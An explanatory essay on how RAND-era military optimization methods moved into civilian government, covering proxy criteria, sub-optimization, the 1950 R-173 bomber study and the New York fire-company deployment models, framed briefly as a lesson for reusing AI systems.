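# Military Optimization Methods in Civilian Use: What Happens to Their Objectives, and the Lessons for Reusing AI Systems

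## How military planning methods came into civilian government

From the 1940s, American mathematicians, economists and engineers who worked for the armed forces developed ways to calculate which bomber tactics, air defenses and weapons purchases to choose. In the 1960s and 1970s, federal agencies, states and cities applied these methods to fire protection, policing, health programs and urban planning. Some of these efforts saved money or improved a service. Others brought in goals, measures and assumptions that suited a war but not a city, and in several cases people still dispute whether the method or the officials who used it deserve the blame. The problem has returned with artificial intelligence, because developers train a system toward one objective and other people then use it for something else.

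Operations research uses data and mathematics to improve an operation that is already running. Systems analysis extends it to choices among future systems, budgets and policies. The RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, was largely responsible for this extension. According to RAND's *Our History*, the Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with Douglas Aircraft, to retain the civilian talent that had helped win the war. RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948.

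### From bomber formations to future wars

Operations research became a distinct occupation early in the Second World War, mostly because officers could not rely on experience to plan for new weapons, above all radar. The RAND handbook *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968) lists typical questions: when to start dropping foil strips to confuse enemy radar, how to search for submarines, and where to place destroyers around a convoy.

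In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955), an economist at RAND, uses a favorite example: what formation bombers should fly when they attack targets deep in Germany. The planners had a known number of B-17s and could not change the targets, the bombs or the German defenses. Besides the formation, perhaps only the flight path could vary, so an analyst who simplified boldly had two, four or at most sixteen cases to compare. The test was also simple. The best option was the one that lost the fewest aircraft for a given amount of destruction. For an attack of the same size, looking for the most destruction for a given loss of aircraft would give the same answer.

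Analysts ranked bomber formations by a criterion, a practical test used in place of the full goal. The full goal was to win the war, but nobody could calculate how much a formation contributed to that. The criterion was to lose fewer bombers for the same damage to the target, which was so close to what every commander wanted that there was little to argue about. Crews would also soon fly again, so if a formation did badly, the number of aircraft that returned gave some sign of it.

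After the war RAND turned to forces that would exist anywhere from two to fifteen years later, and most of the factors that had been fixed could now vary. Hitch calculates that if ten factors, such as speed, range, bases and enemy defenses, can each take only two values, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, cases to compare. With four values each, there are more than a million. Relying on best guesses does not help much either, because if each of ten guesses has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent.

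Analysts also had no way to test whether a study was valid. Quade and Boucher's book acknowledges this, noting that the systems under study were years from use and that experience of large-scale war might no longer be an adequate guide after the changes in weapons since 1945. A poor bomber formation soon leads to lost aircraft, but the flaws in a plan for nuclear war might stay hidden until the war itself.

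The argument for doing the analysis anyway was that the alternative was often worse, and Hitch gives an example. The Air Force armed certain interceptors so that each had an estimated 50 percent chance of killing a bomber it met, which was far better than anything in the last war and satisfied most experienced officers. RAND's analysts found that the whole cost of getting an interceptor into position to fire was so high that even lavish spending on armament would hardly change it. More armament would raise the kill probability by nearly half and reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 percent, so economizing on it made no sense. Hitch admits that some officers had probably worked this out without even a rough calculation, but the doctrine did not change until the analysts presented their study.

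The first dispute over applying these methods to a new use took place inside the military. Around 1950, RAND's weapons analysts also began to study national strategy, and experienced Pentagon analysts told them that techniques for selecting weapons would not carry over because strategy was an art. Quade and Boucher call these skeptics "only partially right" because much did carry over, though RAND also had to develop new concepts. The two fields were never sharply separated, and Quade (1972), in *Systems Analysis*, sees no reason to distinguish them any longer. The two terms are still useful because they indicate how far a question is from an operation that someone can observe.

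### The parts of an optimization tool

A small invented case shows what goes into such a calculation. A town's health department has one van for measles vaccinations, with a nurse for 40 hours a week, and must divide the hours between two neighborhoods, Northside and Southside. Last year the nurse gave 12 shots an hour in Northside and 8 in Southside. The town council has promised each neighborhood at least 8 hours. If *x* is the number of hours in Northside and *y* the number in Southside, the department's planning tool has to

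maximize 12*x* + 8*y*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 40, *x* ≥ 8 and *y* ≥ 8.

The answer is 32 hours for Northside and the minimum of 8 for Southside, which makes 448 shots a week.

The department wants fewer children with measles. It cannot easily measure how much one van contributes to that goal, so it counts shots as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The weekly total of shots is the tool's objective, the quantity it must maximize (other tools minimize theirs). The options are the different ways of splitting the week. The constraints, or limits on the options, are the 40 hours and the council's promise. The data are last year's rates. The decision-maker is the health director, who can follow the tool's answer or ignore it. Hitch lists similar elements for military studies: objectives, alternative ways of reaching them, the costs of each, a model that connects these things, and a criterion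 for choosing.

Now suppose the director learns that three in four of the children the nurse vaccinates in Northside would have got the shot from a family doctor anyway, compared with one in four in Southside. An hour in Northside then protects 3 extra children, and an hour in Southside protects 6. If the director sets the tool to maximize extra children protected, the plan reverses to 8 hours in Northside and 32 in Southside. This protects 216 extra children a week, compared with 144 under the first plan. The first plan's arithmetic was correct, and it did produce the most shots.

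If a neighboring county takes over the tool to plan flu shots for old people, this is a transfer. The county applies a tool from its source setting (the use it was built for) in a target setting (the new use). Any part of the tool can carry over. The county will probably notice the measles data and replace them. It is less likely to notice that the 8-hour minimum comes from a promise made by another town's council, or that the options include only van hours and no reminder letters. Counting shots will seem so natural that perhaps nobody will ask whether it is still a good proxy. An assumption about who makes the decisions can carry over too. The first director knew both neighborhoods and sometimes overruled the tool. If the county hands it to a clerk who does whatever it prints, the tool's suggestions become final decisions.

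When a transfer goes wrong, it matters whether the fault lay in the method, the model or the measure, but people who argue about such cases often confuse them. The method in the example is linear programming, a general technique that contains nothing specific to measles and makes a weighted sum as large or as small as possible under limits that are also weighted sums. The model is the description of the van's week, with two neighborhoods, 40 hours and steady rates. The measure is the number used to score a plan, initially the number of shots given and later the number of extra children protected. Only the measure was at fault in the first plan, but the model could fail as well. In the model, the thirtieth hour in Northside yields as many shots as the first, which stops being true once the nurse runs out of children to vaccinate.

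George Dantzig, the mathematician who developed linear programming for the Air Force, met this last objection early on. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalls presenting the idea to a meeting of well-known economists and statisticians, where the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. The mathematician John von Neumann answered that Dantzig had stated his axioms, and that people should use the method only if their application satisfied them. Dantzig grants that Hotelling was right about the world, but adds that systems of linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations that planners meet. Von Neumann's reply is a fair defense of the method, and it makes whoever builds the model responsible for checking that the axioms hold. That check won't reveal a badly chosen measure, because a plan can satisfy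 every axiom and still maximize the wrong thing.

### From the Air Force to city hall

In 1946 colleagues challenged Dantzig, then Mathematical Advisor to the Air Force Comptroller, to find a faster way of computing schedules for deployment, training and supply. The military called such a schedule a "program", which is where linear programming got its name. The planners had no stated objective to maximize and relied instead on a large, ad hoc collection of ground rules issued by people in authority. They needed these rules because no one could compare all the possible plans, since even 70 men can be assigned to 70 jobs in more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways.

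In *Linear Programming*, a later memoir, Dantzig writes that by mid-1947 he had decided to replace the ground rules with an explicit objective function, a formula that gives every plan a score. That summer he proposed the simplex method, which finds the plan with the best score without examining them all. Fifty years later he still counted replacing the ground rules among his main early contributions, although the National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of him, warns against crediting him with the concept of an objective itself.

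This change mattered a great deal when the methods were later transferred to civilian use. A general's ground rule plainly belongs to the general's problem, whereas an objective function is written as algebra, which anyone can copy to a different problem. The algebra also has the advantage that anyone can inspect it and argue with it.

Businesses adopted military planning methods before civilian government did. In 1952 Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Mellon applied linear programming to blending petroleum into gasoline, and according to Dantzig, commercial uses soon eclipsed military ones. The methods suited companies because, as Quade and Boucher point out, a firm usually has a single overall objective, profit, and can express it in the same terms as its costs. A city government has to weigh fires, crime, sickness and noise without a common unit for measuring them.

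Systems analysis reached government through the Pentagon. In 1961 Hitch left RAND to become comptroller of the Defense Department under Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense. He brought program budgeting, formally the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which ties budgets to stated objectives and compares the costs and effects of alternatives. David Novick of RAND's Cost Analysis Department had first proposed it in its modern form. McNamara put PPBS into practice in less than two years, and in August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson directed all federal departments to adopt it. By 1968, according to Quade and Boucher, civil administrators at every level of American government were taking it up.

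Some states had started before the federal government. In 1964 California hired aerospace companies to study its public problems, and by 1966 North American Aviation had studied transportation in the state, Aerojet-General had studied waste, Lockheed had studied the flow of information, and Space-General had studied crime and delinquency.

Much of the confidence in using these methods in civilian government came from the space program. In October 1965 Senator Gaylord Nelson asked the Senate why a specialist who could put a man in space could not also "figure out a way to keep him out of jail". He also raised traffic and pollution, and said the country could solve such problems if it had the wit to apply its scientific know-how. He spoke almost four years before the first moon landing. The later and better-known version of his argument was that a country able to put a man on the moon should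 be able to fix its problems on earth.

Military researchers and city governments also had practical reasons to work together. *How Cold War military analysis and New Deal resource analysis shaped cities* (Dizikes, 2015) describes the historian Jennifer Light's finding that RAND researchers expected military and space funding to shrink once the Vietnam War ended and the Apollo program had reached the moon, so they looked for other places to use their skills. Many American cities were in economic decline and had seen serious unrest, and their governments were eager for help. Light adds that many scientists and engineers were also motivated by a belief that all complex systems are fundamentally alike, so that tools for one should work on another. RAND's own account is more idealistic. American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would exploit poverty and inequality abroad, and RAND's researchers,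 who studied those conditions overseas, recognized them at home. The accounts are compatible, though an institution's history of itself is weak evidence about whether it needed the money.

The timing fits Light's account reasonably well. According to a summary of David Jardini's work in RAND's archives, posted on the research-grant database Grantome, RAND's trustees decided on July 14, 1966, to end the organization's exclusively military focus. That was less than a year after Johnson's order, while the war in Vietnam was still growing. Three years later RAND and New York City set up a joint institute.

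California's case was similar, according to Ida Hoos, a Berkeley sociologist and the movement's sharpest critic at the time. In *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, Hoos (1968) explains the 1964 contracts partly by politics, writing that Governor Edmund Brown expected cuts in defense and aerospace jobs and wanted other work for the people who would lose them. Hoos also charges that the analysts applied their assumptions and rules from defense unchanged, although weapons and welfare programs need very different standards, and that the prestige of defense and space work protected the methods from criticism. Hoos had read many of the reports, but the paper is a polemic and names few studies that a reader could check.

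Four years later, RAND's Edward Quade agreed that systems analysis had struggled more in domestic policy than in strategic warfare. He argued that people see errors as far more serious in war than in domestic affairs, so domestic analysis had more trouble competing with political pressure. But he also reported that social problems were forcing analysts to rely more on expert judgment and to handle criteria in new ways, which put him closer to the critic than the tone of their writing suggests.

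## Choosing what to maximize: the criterion problem

One of the earliest warnings about using military methods in civilian work came from RAND. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) argued that the value of operations research depends above all on how shrewdly analysts choose their criteria, and that most gave the choice little thought. They used the first plausible criterion that came to mind, or if several did, they tried them all and compromised, or let a commander do so. An analyst who uses the wrong criterion answers the wrong question, even if the calculations are correct. Hitch, who took program budgeting to the Pentagon eight years later, warned that unless the field learned to tell good criteria from bad ones, its methods might prove "worse than useless" to its new clients in government and industry.

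Hitch had encountered the problem firsthand. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017), a study by a retired Air Force officer, reports that RAND's economists came across it in RAND's own early work on air war, including a huge analysis of nuclear bombers finished in 1950.

### A stand-in for the real goal

The fullest early account of the problem is *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), a lecture by Hitch's colleague Roland McKean. He points out that "efficiency" means nothing until someone decides what counts as useful output. All the energy that goes into a steam engine comes out again in some form, so every engine would be 100 percent efficient if all its output counted.

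McKean calls a criterion a proximate indicator because it stands in for the profit or welfare that nobody can calculate. His main example is a maker of industrial machinery deciding how to deliver parts to customers. The firm wants profit, but its researchers might look for the most deliveries at a given cost, the lowest cost for a given number of deliveries, or the most revenue for a given outlay. These tests may lead to different choices of delivery method.

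McKean illustrates the danger with a joke about a motorcycle policeman chasing a motorist who has had his car modified to do 120 miles an hour. The policeman has almost caught up when the motorist accelerates and disappears. The policeman thinks his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to see what is wrong with it. He had been judging his own speed by the gap between the two vehicles, which works only as long as the other driver does nothing unusual.

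McKean gives three reasons why no study can find the truly best option:

- Analysts compare only a few options. The machinery firm might weigh railroads against its own trucks and never think of air freight. The missing option can be hard to spot, because things that compete for the same money often look nothing alike. In that sense even pianos and gumdrops are alternatives.
- Analysts can allow for only a few of the events outside their control. If management moves the plant, or sales suddenly grow on the West Coast, the best delivery method may change.
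- The criterion is always imperfect, even for a firm that cares only about profit. One policy may bring more profit next year and another more in five years, or a higher average with a greater risk of huge losses. The choice then depends on how the managers feel about risk and delay, which nobody can write down exactly. In practice they settle for something like the cheapest way to deliver parts within 48 hours.

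McKean concludes that nobody can show incomplete optimization generally leads toward the real goal, and that some of it may do worse than flipping coins. If he is right, faster computers and longer lists of options will not by themselves bring a plan closer to what the client wants.

Hitch hoped that analysts would develop methods for judging criteria, and he looked to economics for help. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a follow-up paper from the same year, quotes his view that only economic theory had tried to explore how criteria at lower and higher levels of an organization fit together. Mathematics had less to offer. In *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, published alongside Hitch's article, Marshall (1953) found perhaps one point in the article that needed mathematical treatment, a rule for allocating scarce resources.

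In their later joint book, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), Hitch and McKean state, in a passage Watts quotes, that there is no all-purpose criterion. The right test depends on which options are open, what the decision-maker has to take as given, and even what can be measured. Watts reaches the same view after comparing cases from submarine warfare to national income statistics, though he admits that he cannot prove it and did not choose his cases at random.

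### Costs in someone else's accounts

Choosing a good criterion is harder because the machinery firm's delivery department is only one part of the company. No chief executive can compare every option in a large organization, so each level divides up its money and leaves the details to the level below. McKean calls these lower-level choices sub-optimization. Organizations cannot avoid them, but a department can do well by its own criterion and still harm the whole organization. For example, a foreman who slows the production line to reduce rejected parts might cost the firm more in lost sales than it saves in scrap. McKean thought this risk was greater in government than in business, because government has no profit to measure. An office may end up judging itself by licenses granted per dollar or letters per typist.

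Much of the harm goes unnoticed because the costs appear in another department's accounts. If the delivery department starts using trucks, other departments may no longer have enough freight to fill a railroad car and may have to pay more to ship the rest. If the firm already has idle trucks, the delivery department may treat them as free, although someone else could use them. Benefits can also be overlooked, since advertisements painted on the trucks would help sales without making deliveries any cheaper. McKean, following Hitch, compares this to a factory that burns soft coal, whose owner pays for the coal but not for the neighbors' higher laundry bills and possibly higher doctors' bills.

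McKean advises analysts in a department to use the test that top executives would use if they examined the question themselves. Charging departments for what they use can help. The Navy had begun charging military units for clothing, printing and sea transport that they had previously received free. McKean thought this could work well for clothing, because people who buy uniforms from an allowance take care of them, but he was much less keen on having soldiers buy their rifles and hand grenades that way.

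### When the best ratio is the worse choice

McKean also recommends comparing options by gains minus costs, and warns against using the ratio of gains to costs. To see why, suppose the health director from the vaccination example has one free employee, who can run one new project. The employee can either mail reminder letters to families or open an evening clinic, and the director has estimated how much each would save the town in medical bills.

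| Project | Cost | Medical bills avoided | Savings per dollar spent | Savings minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder letters | $2,000 | $10,000 | $5.00 | $8,000 |
| Evening clinic | $40,000 | $100,000 | $2.50 | $60,000 |

The town would be $52,000 better off with the clinic, even though the letters are twice as good by the ratio. The ratio would be a sound guide if the director could repeat the mailing 20 times with the same effect each time, because $40,000 spent on letters would then avoid $200,000 in bills. But the town has only one list of families, and the twentieth letter to the same address would achieve very little.

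The ratio of gain to cost is a safe criterion when either the gain or the cost is fixed. If every plan costs $40,000, the plan with the highest savings per dollar also has the highest savings. Wartime planners could safely use a ratio to compare bomber formations because they looked at losses for a given amount of destruction. When gains and costs both vary, the ratio can mislead because it doesn't show how large either one is. Hitch and McKean made this point in their 1960 discussion of criterion errors.

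### Guns on merchant ships

Wartime analysts also had to choose criteria, and sometimes they nearly chose badly. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook by two former leaders of wartime operations research for the US Navy, gives an example involving antiaircraft guns. Early in the war, air attacks in the Mediterranean seriously damaged many British merchant ships. The obvious answer was to give the ships guns and gun crews, but this was expensive, and the guns were needed in many other places. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 percent of attacks. People argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth installing.

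The analysts who finally examined the records realized that the guns should be judged by how well they protected the ships, not by how many planes they shot down. They compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no guns or did not use them. Enemy pilots were considerably less accurate under fire, both in low-level attacks and in dive-bombing. According to Morse and Kimball, the guns more than paid for themselves by cutting a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half.

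The comparison was imperfect. A crew that had no time to react would count among those that did not fire, and a pilot who surprises a ship probably also aims better, so surprise may explain part of the difference. But the analysts were now measuring whether the guns served their purpose.

A better measure could also show that new equipment wasn't worth its cost. The Allies fitted about 600 merchant ships with nets to stop torpedoes. The nets could stop 85 percent of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20 percent of their air-propelled ones. Given the mix that submarines carried, and because the nets covered only three-quarters of a ship, this came to 44 percent protection, which seemed to strongly favor nets. The analysts then compared the cost of the whole program with the value of the ships it had saved. Submarines had torpedoed 25 ships fitted with nets, but only 10 of these were known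 to have had their nets out. The nets had saved the equivalent of three or four ships with their cargoes, and the program had cost about twice what those were worth. The analysts recommended against fitting nets to any more ships.

In another case the best criterion was a ratio, the percentage of all ships crossing the ocean that were lost. The analysts used it and found that large convoys were safer than small ones. Counting losses per attack would have shown no advantage, because large convoys lost about as many ships per attack as small ones. Using the percentage was harmless because the Allies needed to get roughly the same number of ships across either way.

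Morse and Kimball expected similar questions in civilian work. They ask whether a traffic system should aim for fewer accidents, more traffic or some ratio of the two, and answer that the executive in charge must help decide. McKean puts more of the burden on analysts. Clients can describe their general aims, he writes, but nobody will hand the analyst a suitable criterion "on a platter". When no single criterion will do, he suggests setting out the features of each option and letting the client choose, as if the client were shopping for a television. The two views imply different answers about who should have caught the mistake when a tool fails.

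### RAND's bomber study of 1950

Watts connects the economists' worries with an analysis of nuclear bombers, the Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis, or R-173. The study grew out of the hope that mathematics could provide a science of warfare. Warren Weaver, who had headed the US government's Applied Mathematics Panel during World War II, wanted a general theory of "military worth", by which he meant the largest excess of return over cost. Several of RAND's leaders shared this hope, and by mid-1947 they had put Edwin Paxson, who had worked with Weaver on the panel, in charge of the bomber study.

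Paxson set out to describe every part of an atomic attack on the Soviet Union in mathematical terms. Preliminary work suggested that the aircraft design alone would take well over a hundred equations and relationships. Paxson and Edward Quade also modeled duels between bombers and interceptors. For one position of the two aircraft, they calculated that the interceptor had a 60 percent chance of shooting down the bomber, but in the Second World War the figure for a similar position had been 2 percent.

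By June 1949 the study seemed far from finished, and Frank Collbohm, who ran RAND, pressed Paxson for results. Paxson narrowed the question to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike. He assumed the Air Force would have a fixed amount of fissile material, the explosive core of an atomic bomb, and a fixed sum of money to buy and run a bomber force for four years. Even this narrower study, which RAND completed in March 1950, covered 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

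Paxson's team ranked bombers by three ratios: damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost. On this basis they recommended turboprops, which use a turbine to drive a propeller. These would be cheap, have a good range without refueling, and perform just well enough to reach the Soviet Union's main industries. The ideal weight depended on which ratio they used. It was about 107,000 pounds for the first two ratios and about 170,000 pounds, almost 60 percent more, for damage per crew lost.

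The ratio of damage to a fixed cost is harmless because the cost cannot vary. McKean's objection does apply to the ratios based on losses. A force that destroyed 10 targets and lost 2 crews would score better on damage per crew lost than one that destroyed 60 targets and lost 20, although the larger attack might have decided the war.

Critics in the Air Force focused on the assumptions behind the ratios. General George Kenney of the Air University, the service's center for officer education, complained to the Air Force chief of staff in June 1950 and had his staff prepare a detailed critique. They argued that turboprops came out ahead largely because the study assumed small budgets, and that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money. They also objected that the study counted only one strike, although bombers that survive the first attack can fly again. A more realistic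 study with several strikes would probably favor jets.

The budget and the single strike were different kinds of mistake. The budget was a constraint, and it was reasonable when Paxson's team adopted it, because President Truman's budget proposal for fiscal 1950 had limited defense spending to $14.3 billion. RAND's analysts could hardly have predicted that North Korea would invade the South in June 1950, or that the Defense Department's budget would then rise to more than $47 billion for 1951 and more than $60 billion for 1952. The single strike was part of the objective, and it is harder to excuse because a surviving bomber has value under any budget.

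The Air Force rejected the recommendation, partly for practical reasons. It had already ordered its first jet bombers, the medium-range B-47s, and had settled on an all-jet design for the long-range B-52 in October 1948. Watts thinks the long career of the B-52, which was still flying when he wrote, does much to vindicate the decision. This is fairly weak evidence, because the B-52 never had to carry out the attack that Paxson's team modeled, and the Air Force spent decades modifying it for other work. The Air University's critique is more convincing, although it came from a service already committed to jets.

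Watts prefers a shorter RAND study of air defense from 1948. The Air Force wanted to know how to defend the United States against atomic bombers. The engineer James Lipp and his group observed that even a defense that stopped 90 percent of the attackers would still allow catastrophic damage. They declined to recommend a system until someone had considered American strategy and foreign policy as a whole, and suggested that money spent on first-class intelligence would buy more protection. Their criterion was much broader than Paxson's, but it left the Air Force without the plan it had asked for. The historian David Jardini judges that this study, too, got mired in complexity.

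R-173 had a poor objective even though nobody had transferred it from another use. RAND designed it for the Air Force to answer a question about bombers, and the man who led the work had analyzed bombing during the war. So if a method with military origins fails in a city, as critics later alleged of the models used to close fire stations, the failure does not by itself show that the transfer caused it. The objective may have been bad from the start. To blame the transfer, a critic has to identify something that worked, or at least made sense, in the original setting and stopped doing so in the new one.

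Although the Air Force turned down the bomber, it kept using systems analysis. Watts reports that the Senior Officers Board, which planned the service's purchases, quickly embraced the method. The Air Force was then arguing with the Navy over which service would deliver atomic weapons, and many officers saw that the apparent scientific rigor of such studies would help them compete for money. A method can therefore spread for reasons largely unrelated to whether its answers are right.

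### The case for the analysts

Watts criticizes R-173 harshly but points out that Paxson's team faced a much harder problem than wartime analysts did. The British could paint their night-flying antisubmarine aircraft white instead of black and soon see whether it helped, and the dispute over the merchant-ship guns ended because someone could look up what had happened to the ships. Paxson's team had no such records it could use to correct its mistakes.

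In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture to an Air Force audience, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) went further, arguing that the analyst's difficulties are the decision-maker's own. His example is the B-36 bomber. American planners conceived it in April 1941 so that the United States could still bomb Germany if Britain fell. By 1943 Britain was safe, and the B-36 became insurance against setbacks in the Pacific and trouble with the B-29 bomber. After the war it was a hedge against losing access to overseas bases, and after Hiroshima it offered a way to carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union. An analyst who had picked the perfect criterion in 1941 would have had to replace it several times.

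Wohlstetter also explains why people so easily leave objectives unexamined. "One man's means is another man's objective," he says. The Air Force asks for an interceptor, a contractor sets up a group to build its fire control system, and a team within that group works toward a radar that can scan 70 degrees to either side. People at each level have to treat their instructions as fixed, or they would never finish anything. But someone must occasionally ask what the Air Force wants the interceptor for.

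People often complained about the assumptions in systems analyses, and Wohlstetter concedes that they were sometimes right. He replies that officers who decide without such a study make assumptions too, and that theirs are harder to see. R-173 supports him. Paxson's team had written down the fixed budget and the single strike, so Kenney's staff could find both and work out what would change without them. They would have had more trouble arguing with a general's hunch. But writing down the assumptions helped the Air Force only because it had people who could challenge them and the authority to reject the recommendation.

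## Response time as a stand-in for lives saved: the New York fire models

In January 1968 RAND began to study how New York City's fire department used its engines, ladder trucks and crews. The work became part of the New York City-RAND Institute, whose trustees were appointed jointly by the city and RAND (Walker, 1975, *The Deployment of Emergency Services*). It continued until the institute closed in September 1975. The analysts could not calculate how many lives a given set of firehouses would save, so they judged each plan by how quickly firefighters would arrive.

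The main history of the Fire Project is *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Kolesar was one of the project's analysts, so the history is partly an account of his own work.

### An overloaded fire department

Between 1963 and 1968, the yearly number of alarms in New York rose from 116,000 to 227,000, while the department's firefighting resources hardly grew. Some fire companies (crews with one engine or ladder truck) went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's budget director wanted a research institute for the city's problems. When the Ford Foundation did not fund one, he approached RAND.

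Most of the first staff were military systems analysts from Santa Monica. They were assigned to improve communications, because the department still used a telegraph system designed for horse-drawn engines. They soon concluded that it was more important to know how many companies the city needed, where to station them and how many to send to each alarm. As the work became more mathematical, RAND recruited management scientists from Columbia University, including Kolesar, Edward Ignall, Arthur Swersey and Kenneth Rider.

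The Fire Project's analysts went to fires with the crews, slept in firehouses, sat beside the dispatchers and read old reports of fatal fires. The team also spent months cleaning up the department's punch cards, which held five years of alarms that nobody had ever analyzed. Hoos's charge against the aerospace analysts in California, that they applied their defense assumptions unchanged, doesn't fit the Fire Project well.

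Their first major tool was a computer simulation. It generated alarms, or took them from real incidents, and traced which companies would respond. According to a RAND description of the program, *Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, users could compare policies by delays, the workload on each unit and the coverage left for the next fire. Testing the same policies in the real city would have been expensive or dangerous.

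### The presumption about lives

The analysts knew they were using a proxy. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discuss the use of "internal measures of performance as proxies for global ones" and treat loss of life as an important but rare event. Response time is easier to plan by because every alarm has one, whereas in a district with a few fire deaths a year, it may take many years to find out whether moving a company changed the number of deaths.

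Response time also depends directly on where the companies are. In *Application of Fire Protection Models in Urban Planning*, a master's report that sets out RAND's formulas, Thomas (1977) points out that travel time is generally the only large part of response time that a change in deployment affects. The formulas estimate travel time, from when a company sets off until it reaches the alarm, and leave out the time dispatchers need to handle the call.

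*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall and colleagues, 1975) states the assumption that shorter response times will mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Thomson (2012), a consultant on fire operations, quotes the passage.

The city could make some decisions without knowing how much harm a minute of delay does. If an extra minute did the same harm at every fire, the plan with the least total travel time would also result in the least harm. But to decide whether a fire company was worth its cost, the city needed to know how much harm a delay does. It also needed to know whether a minute matters more in an old wooden house than in a fireproof office building.

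RAND later estimated the effect in *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), using records of 115,000 building fires in New York from 1968 to 1970. The study counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents, and estimated that 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the companies set out. In nine of the ten cases it examined, the share of fires that were serious on arrival rose with the distance the first company had to travel. In frame buildings and others that were not fireproof, the share typically rose by about 5 percent per mile.

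This could mean five percentage points, so that an extra mile would raise a share of 5 percent to 10 percent, or a twentieth of the existing share, which would raise it only to 5.25 percent. Either way, the analysts were right about the direction of the effect, at least for property damage. All of these fires had burned before the city first closed companies on the project's advice, in November 1972, but RAND did not publish the estimate until about two years after the institute had shut down.

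### From square miles to minutes

After many days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and fires, Kolesar wondered why there was no simple general law of fire protection. He had studied under B. O. Koopman, who had derived such laws for submarine searches in the Second World War. Edward Blum, who led the project, answered at once that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies. Blum and Kolesar then spent months developing and testing the idea.

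The law is

*D* = *c*√(*A*/*n*),

where *D* is the average distance in miles from a fire to the nearest company, *A* is the area of the region in square miles, *n* is the number of companies, and *c* is a constant that depends on the street pattern and on how the companies are spread out. If *n* companies share a region evenly, each covers an area of *A*/*n*. A square of that size has sides of √(*A*/*n*), and distances inside it grow or shrink with the sides. Four times as many companies therefore cut the average distance in half. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked the law against theoretical models, simulation data and measurements.

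To turn distance into time, the team had to find out how fast fire engines travel, which nobody in the department knew. They put stopwatches on the trucks. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some of the watches hit firehouse walls or mysteriously fell off the trucks. But the team got its data, and Thomas reports that the analysis covered more than 2,000 runs. On a short run the engine never reaches cruising speed, so the time grows with the square root of the distance. On a longer run each extra mile adds the same amount. With average values from several cities, the time in minutes is

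*T* = 2.10√*D* for runs of up to 0.38 miles, and *T* = 0.65 + 1.70*D* for longer ones.

A quarter of a mile takes a little over one minute and a full mile about 2.4 minutes.

Both formulas can go wrong in a neighborhood where many companies are out fighting other fires, because an empty firehouse protects nobody. The analysts had a version for this too:

*D* = *k*√(*A*/(*n* − *b*)),

where *b* is the average number of busy companies and *k* is a constant slightly different from *c*. In *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (Kolesar, 1975), the same correction appears in a formula for average travel time:

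*ET* = α + β[*A*/(*n* − λ*ES*)]<sup>γ</sup>.

Here λ is the number of alarms per hour and *ES* is the total company time an average alarm uses. The remaining Greek letters are constants estimated from data. Five alarms an hour that each use two company-hours keep ten companies busy on average. Kolesar writes that recent changes to New York's fire engines were partly based on this analysis, so the city did not base all its decisions on the assumption that every company was in its firehouse.

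### Which company to close

The first closings came in November 1972, when alarm rates had fallen a little and the budget was getting tighter. The city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. By 1974 it was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office explicitly asked for more closings. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978, with ten of the companies permanently disbanded. The effect of the closings on the city is still disputed. Wallace and Wallace, who believed that the cuts had set off an epidemic of fires, attacked the models in *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980).

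The analysts used the square-root law for the early decisions. Later the city relied heavily on their firehouse-siting model, which they finished in 1975 as the institute was closing. It was their simplest model and became the most influential. The user enters the position of every firehouse and alarm box and the number of alarms at each box. The program measures the distance from each box to the nearest companies, converts it into travel time and prints averages and maximums for each region, before and after a proposed change. It evaluates only the plans users enter. According to Thomas, a run with 750 alarm boxes and 30 companies cost about $5.

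The siting model assumes that every company is available in its firehouse, and it always sends the nearest one. An invented example shows how much this assumption can matter. A city with two districts of 4 square miles each has to close one fire company. The busy district has 16 companies and 4,000 fires a year, and the quiet district has 4 companies and 500 fires. The constant in the square-root law is 0.6. A planner compares the two possible closings by multiplying the extra distance per fire by the number of fires, which gives a total in fire-miles.

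| Where the city closes a company | Average distance before | Average distance after | Extra fire-miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy district, all 16 companies at home | 0.300 miles | 0.310 miles | 39 |
| Quiet district, all 4 companies at home | 0.600 miles | 0.693 miles | 46 |
| Busy district, 10 of 16 companies already out | 0.490 miles | 0.537 miles | 187 |

If every company is in its firehouse, the planner should close one in the busy district, even though that district has eight times as many fires as the quiet one. Calculating in minutes leads to the same choice. By the average travel-time formula, closing a company would delay firefighters by about 1 second per fire in the busy district and about 9 seconds per fire in the quiet one.

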